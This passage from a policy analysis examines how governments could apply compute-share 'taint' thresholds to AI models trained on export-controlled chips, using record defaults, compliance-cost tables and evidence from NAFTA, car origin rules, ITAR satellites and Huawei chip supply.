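Suppose the hypothetical developer has good records from countries A, C and D, but none from B, where it generated the synthetic data using 1.0 unit of computing on controlled chips. Officials know the size of the dataset and can estimate how much computing it took, but they don't know which chips were used. The table uses a 25% limit, leaves out experiments, and assumes that 40% of AI computing in B runs on controlled chips.

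| Treatment of B's work | Controlled / total (units) | Share | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Full records | 3.0 / 10.01 | 30.0% | Tainted |
| Ignore undocumented work | 2.0 / 9.01 | 22.2% | Untainted |
| Default at B's average of 40% | 2.4 / 10.01 | 24.0% | Untainted |
| The same, with a 30% mark-up | 2.52 / 10.01 | 25.2% | Tainted |
| Treat B's work as wholly controlled | 3.0 / 10.01 | 30.0% | Tainted |
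| Presume the whole model tainted | Not calculated | None | Tainted |

If officials ignored undocumented work, a developer could turn a tainted model into an untainted one by losing the records. Using the national average as the default doesn't prevent this, because the developer used more controlled chips than average. Adding the EU's mark-up of 10% for 2026 or 20% for 2027 would still leave the model just below 25%, and only the 30% mark-up takes it over. If the aim is to get developers to produce records, the default should therefore be close to the worst plausible case.

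A high default can also be wrong. If B's chips were in fact uncontrolled, the true share would be 20%, but the model would still count as tainted under the last three rows. The developer could correct this by finding an invoice, which is much easier than proving how a supplier's supplier treated its workers.

The forced-labor law's "wholly or in part" wording would make B's records irrelevant, because the reinforcement learning in C used controlled chips. Under the knowledge standard, the result depends on the party. The developer rented the chips in B and can hardly claim ignorance, but a bank that bought the finished model could, unless the gap in the record or something else should have made it suspicious.

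Default values for models should apply to single stages. Suppose C's records were missing instead, and a company in D had bought the weights from C. Under the carbon levy's rule for ingredients, the buyer would have to use a default for everything it bought, even though A's records show 7.0 units on uncontrolled chips. If the default covered only reinforcement learning, the buyer could still use A's records.

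### Inherited weights

Small and open developers have a serious objection to presumptions of this kind. A volunteer who downloads a published model and fine-tunes it has no contractual right to the original developer's records, and the developer may have closed or may refuse to reply. A carmaker can demand audit rights from a supplier or find another one, but the volunteer can only choose a different model, whose publisher may have disclosed no more. Large companies that train their own models from random weights would have all the records they need, so a strict presumption would give them an advantage unrelated to which chips anyone used. The shipments that importers apparently abandoned were low in value, which suggests that small projects would be abandoned too.

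Without any presumption, though, a company with controlled chips would benefit from staying silent, as the hypothetical developer does. It could keep no records, or publish its weights through a small affiliate that claimed to know nothing about them.

There is reasonable evidence that businesses trace their inputs when the law requires it. CSIS cites a 2023 survey in which 69% of corporate representatives said they were checking suppliers against the forced-labor list. Journalists who tested "Italian" tomato paste found Chinese tomatoes in some of the jars sold in Britain and the EU but in none sold in the United States. After the government listed a Chinese parts maker, a German carmaker reported that its cars contained the listed company's parts and replaced them in port. But these were mostly large businesses, and CSIS found that companies reacted more to detentions and new listings than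 to the law's existence. In July 2025, when customs stopped only 14 shipments, an importer could reasonably have concluded that poor records carried little risk.

The argument for a presumption is convincing when applied to the company that trained the original weights, but not when applied to everyone who later downloads them. Each bale of cotton needs its own evidence, but all copies of a model are identical, so one training record, linked to the file by its hash, can serve every later developer. DeepSeek's published chip-hours show that a developer of open models can provide much of this information if it wants to.

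A government could therefore require the record from the original developer and publish the result in a register. Someone who fine-tuned a registered model would document only her own work. A large company that built on an unregistered model would face the default, while a small developer who did so would be liable only after officials had published a finding or given her notice.

A milder procedure for small developers could follow the EU's Forced Labour Regulation, which applies from December 2027. Steptoe's *Human Rights Due Diligence vs Documentary Compliance* contrasts the European approach with the American one. Under the EU regulation, the authorities must establish that forced labor was involved, but they can decide on the available facts if a company withholds information. A similar rule for models would require the volunteer to hand over the information she had, but not to prove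 which chips a stranger used.

Some developers will have dissolved before the rule existed, leaving no one to ask about their models. Officials would have to classify these models themselves, probably from each model's size and release date and the chips available to its developer at the time. Some classifications would be wrong, so anyone who later found better evidence should be able to have them changed.

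## How developers would respond to a threshold

A developer that knows the limit and the penalty in advance can plan its training around them. Manufacturers have long done this with rules of origin, where they can change suppliers until their goods qualify, pay the ordinary duty, or stop selling in that country. Under a taint rule, a developer could move enough training to uncontrolled chips to stay within the limit, accept the penalty, or give up the market, although the last two are the same if the penalty is a sales ban.

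For a limit on the compute share, the cost of complying is:

Extra cost = (controlled units − limit × total units) × price difference per unit

Complying with a threshold makes sense for a developer if access to the market is worth more than the extra cost of complying. If the developer can instead pay a levy and keep selling, that cost must also be lower than the levy.

### The hypothetical developer's choice

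In the invented budget, both kinds of chip cost about $4 million per unit of 10^24 operations, so the developer could switch at no extra cost. Suppose instead that controlled chips cost $1.72 million per unit and uncontrolled ones still cost $4.0 million. The whole project then costs about $93 million, and each unit moved to uncontrolled chips adds $2.28 million.

If synthetic data counts and experiments do not, 3.0 of the model's 10.01 units ran on controlled chips. The developer would have to move about 0.5 units off those chips to meet a 25% limit, at a cost of $1.1 million, or all 3.0 units to meet a zero limit, at a cost of $6.8 million. Diluting the share to 25% would cost much more than moving the 0.5 units.

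Under the table's assumptions, a developer over the limit can still sell the model if it pays a 2.5% levy, which is $5 million on sales of $200 million.

| Limit | Units to move | Cost of moving ($ million) | Cheaper choice | Units left on controlled chips |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 25% | 0.5 | 1.1 | Comply | 2.5 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 4.6 | Comply | 1.0 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 5.7 | Pay the levy | 3.0 |
| 0% | 3.0 | 6.8 | Pay the levy | 3.0 |

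Controlled computing is lowest at a limit of about 8%, where moving the work costs almost exactly as much as the levy. Under a stricter limit, the developer would rather pay the levy. It then has no reason to keep any work on the more expensive chips, so controlled computing returns to its original level.

Under a sales ban, the developer would compare the cost of moving with its profit from the market. If it expected a profit of $50 million, it would comply even if the limit were zero. If it expected $3 million, it would comply with a 25% limit but leave the market at 10%. These sums omit the cost of rewriting software for different chips and of waiting for enough of them, either of which could exceed $1.1 million.

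### How NAFTA changed what Mexican firms bought

There is good evidence that companies change their purchases to satisfy origin rules. *From Final Goods to Inputs* (Conconi, Puccio and colleagues, 2018) converts NAFTA's product rules into more than 700,000 pairs, each linking a finished good to an input that its producer had to buy in North America. In one case from 2001, a Mexican trouser maker faced duties of 9.2% in the United States and 17.5% in Canada, instead of zero, because it had used cotton yarn from the Philippines.

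The study compares Mexican imports in 1991, before NAFTA, with those in 2003. For each input, Conconi and colleagues measured the difference in growth between imports from outside NAFTA and imports from the United States and Canada. They then tested whether this gap was larger for inputs restricted by more rules. A general fall in Mexican demand for yarn would not distort the result, because it would affect American and Philippine suppliers alike. Mexican lobbying is also an unlikely explanation, since about 90% of the rules came from an earlier agreement between the United States and Canada.

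Conconi and colleagues found that the strict rules reduced the growth of affected imports from outside NAFTA, relative to imports from inside it, by an average of 48 log points, or about 38%. They found no effect when the finished good gained no tariff advantage from qualifying, or when its producer could use a value test instead.

Those exceptions should apply to AI models too. A developer will not change chips if it has nothing to gain, and if a law lets it choose between two tests, it will choose the easier one. The 38% figure applies less well to AI developers, because Mexican firms could turn to established American suppliers, while a developer may have no comparable second source of chips.

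### How a stricter rule can lower regional content

The car industry provides evidence for the reversal in the table. *The Laffer Curve for Rules of Origin* (Head, Mayer and Melitz, 2024) names the effect after the Laffer curve, the idea that tax revenue falls if the tax rate is too high. Suppose a Canadian factory buys its engines in North America and its transmissions in Japan. To meet a stricter content rule, it would have to buy North American transmissions too. If switching costs more than the tariff, the factory pays the tariff, and it can then buy its engines overseas as well.

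In an earlier draft, Head, Mayer and Melitz (2022) fitted their model to data on the parts in North American cars from 2011 to 2019. They estimated that cars would average about 67% regional content with no rule. Raising the requirement from 62.5% to 75% increased the average only from 68.4% to 70.1%. The average peaked at a requirement of 80% and then declined. Most car models would have met the old requirement anyway, and only about a quarter had changed their parts to meet it.

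The position of the peak is uncertain. The draft predicted that the 75% rule would raise employment by 1.2%, but the published version predicts a 0.5% fall across North America when carmakers can relocate assembly. The general mechanism is more dependable, and early customs data support part of it.

According to *The Unintended Consequences of High Regional Content Requirements* (Head, Mayer and Melitz, 2023), 99.4% of car imports from Mexico entered the United States under the agreement's duty-free rate in 2019. By 2021, the regional content requirement had risen to 69% and the share had fallen to 86.8%. The share for trucks barely changed, from 100% to 99.8%. The ordinary American tariff was 2.5% on cars and 25% on trucks, so truck makers had far more to lose by not qualifying. USMCA also introduced wage and steel requirements in this period, so the content rule may not explain the whole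 fall. Still, the difference between cars and trucks is what we would expect from the compliance condition.

The reversal depends on being able to comply in steps. Head and colleagues do not find it in a version of their model with only one part to replace. The hypothetical developer has at least two pieces of work it can move separately. It could leave reinforcement learning where it is and shift synthetic data generation to uncontrolled chips for $2.3 million, which would reduce its share to 20%. But if its software tied both to the same chips, it would have to move all 3.0 units or none. It would then prefer the $5 million levy whether the limit was 25% or zero, so tightening the limit would not change its choice.

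### Satellites without American military parts

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control American military exports, have in effect set a zero limit on controlled content in foreign products. Milbank's *ITAR Reform*, a law firm's analysis, explains that any foreign item containing an ITAR-controlled part became subject to ITAR. Exporters call this the "see-through" rule. Hoffner (2020) recounts in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* that commercial satellites were under ITAR from 1976 until 1996, when the government moved them to looser Commerce Department controls. Congress returned them to ITAR in 1998. A European satellite with one controlled part, whatever the part's value, needed American approval to go to China. According to Learn Export Compliance's *Thales Builds ITAR-Free Satellite for China Avoiding ITAR Components*, the State Department would not grant that approval.

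The French company Alcatel Space began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002, and Thales Alenia Space later took over the line, according to Hoffner. Some customers were Chinese. Others wanted to use Chinese rockets, including the French operator Eutelsat, which launched its W3C satellite on one in October 2011, according to Connectivity Business News.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), 257 organizations reported that export controls had led foreign buyers to avoid American space products or design them out of their systems. Respondents estimated that they had lost between $988 million and $2 billion in sales from 2009 to 2012. "We are the supplier of last choice," one wrote. Another turned down a Canadian company's order for magnets because it could not tell whether the magnets were controlled. Exporters who wanted looser rules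 had a reason to give high estimates, but the survey shows that some buyers designed around the rule and that some sellers restricted themselves more than the law required.

The harm to the American industry as a whole is less clear. The American share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005, a drop that campaigners for reform often cited. Hoffner points out that the telecommunications crash came in between, and that the share reached 69% in 2013 with the same rule in force. Revenue is also counted in the year of launch, often several years after the order, so the 63% partly reflects satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR applied too.

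Thales Alenia Space had built the satellite line around avoiding controlled parts, but the satellites contained them anyway. In a statement published by SpaceNews, the company, which had by then stopped using the label, said that American suppliers had been misclassifying military components as commercial since about 2000. A developer under a zero limit would run the same risk whenever it bought a dataset or rented computers through a reseller.

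The United States moved most commercial satellites out of ITAR in 2014. The see-through rule no longer applies to certain satellite parts once they are built into a product under Commerce Department control, according to slides by Kevin Wolf, a Commerce Department official. For China, however, the government kept the limit at zero. The remaining restrictions have not driven Thales Alenia Space away from American suppliers. In April 2026 the company called the restrictions a risk rather than a showstopper and said it still spent more than $100 million a year in the United States, according to Space Intel Report.

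The ITAR-free label applied only to certain variants of one Thales satellite, and developers could similarly separate their products by market. A company that sells one model abroad and another at home could train the first on uncontrolled chips and use the freed controlled chips for the second. The model sold abroad would be untainted, but the company would do as much controlled computing as before. A rule applied to each model separately cannot prevent this. Separating products this way differs from the mass balancing that the EU rejects for Russian oil, because the two models are made on separate equipment.

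### Substitute chips in late 2026

A threshold constrains developers only while good uncontrolled chips are scarce. If such chips became plentiful and cheap, developers could comply without giving anything up. If there were none, developers could not comply, and the rule would exclude their models from the market.

The main alternatives to American-designed chips are Huawei's Ascend chips, if the rule does not cover them too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $6.4 billion. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each H100-equivalent, the whole site could do the hypothetical model's 3.0 controlled units in about a day and a training run of 10^26 operations in five weeks. One well-connected developer could therefore find enough substitutes,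 but there would not be enough for a whole industry.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip, limits Huawei's total output. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. It expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia a lead in total computing power of roughly 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

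A government can also reduce the scarcity itself. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US research institute, calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

Ascend chips are further along in running models than in training them. On December 1, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek says the system already handles large-scale user traffic, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). Answering users' questions does not count as training compute, but it can indirectly affect the compute share. Brokerage research described in 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) forecasts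 that developers will answer users on Ascend chips and keep their Nvidia chips for improving models. More Chinese chips could then raise the controlled share of training.

The evidence on training is more mixed. An older article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, reported that using Huawei chips had delayed one of DeepSeek's models. Chinese chips have since begun to power training runs, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027.

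In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, partly because the software for domestic chips is unstable and poorly documented. They can still train on domestic chips, but at a higher cost.

The price difference of $2.28 million per unit represents this disadvantage. If better Chinese chips halved that difference, the hypothetical developer could meet a zero limit for $3.4 million and would no longer choose the $5 million levy. More developers would comply, but the rule would also constrain them less.

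### Developers who give their models away

A developer that publishes its weights for free would lose almost nothing from a ban on selling them. It makes no profit from such sales, so even $1.1 million is too much to pay for compliance.

Open developers such as DeepSeek earn money from hosting their models. DeepSeek estimates that each Ascend chip serving V4.1 Flash brings in about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, according to 凤凰网. A ban that also covered access would threaten hosting revenue from the country imposing it, but not from China. Some open developers might also comply because they value foreign users as future customers or for the reputation those users bring them.

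A government could instead ban companies in its own market from hosting or using tainted models. That would affect a cloud company much more than the developer. The cloud company would probably obey, because it could usually replace the model with an untainted one at little cost. The developer would lose only some users, and people elsewhere could keep downloading the weights.

### Strict and lenient limits

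The best reason for a strict threshold is that a lenient one achieves little. At 25%, the hypothetical developer moves half a unit and leaves five-sixths of its controlled computing where it was. A zero limit removes all of it for $6.8 million, about 7% of the project's cost, which a company with large foreign sales could easily afford. The truck figures suggest that producers will meet demanding rules if the penalty is high enough. A zero limit also prevents dilution and arguments about how to count operations.

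Supporters of a lenient threshold can point to carmakers, who increasingly paid the tariff as the rule tightened. They can also cite the Bureau of Industry and Security's survey, in which 128 organizations said export controls had helped create foreign competitors. If a country's own companies make the controlled chips, a zero limit gives every developer who wants to sell there a reason to buy chips elsewhere. NAFTA's rules instead directed demand towards suppliers in the member countries.

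Acting directly on the input may be cheaper than either. Head and colleagues argue that if a government only wants fewer imported parts, a tariff on parts is more efficient than a content rule for cars. In a Dallas Fed analysis, *USMCA trade outlook matters for the U.S*, Martínez García, Sposi and Kelly similarly find that coordinating tariffs would cost less than tightening USMCA's origin rules. For AI, this favours enforcing chip controls better, with a taint rule for developers those controls do not reach.

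If a government adopts a taint rule with a sales ban, the best limit depends on how many developers have much to lose from the ban. Suppose two developers each train a copy of the hypothetical model, and one expects $50 million in profit from the market while the other expects $3 million. With a zero limit, the first moves everything off controlled chips and the second leaves the market, so 3.0 units remain on them. With a 17% limit, both comply and keep 1.7 units each, or 3.4 in total, which is slightly worse. If a third developer also has only $3 million at stake, the totals become 6.0 units under the zero limit and 5.1 under the 17% limit, so the 17% limit does better. A low limit is therefore easier to justify for the few companies that train the largest models and sell them worldwide than for many small developers that could leave the market.
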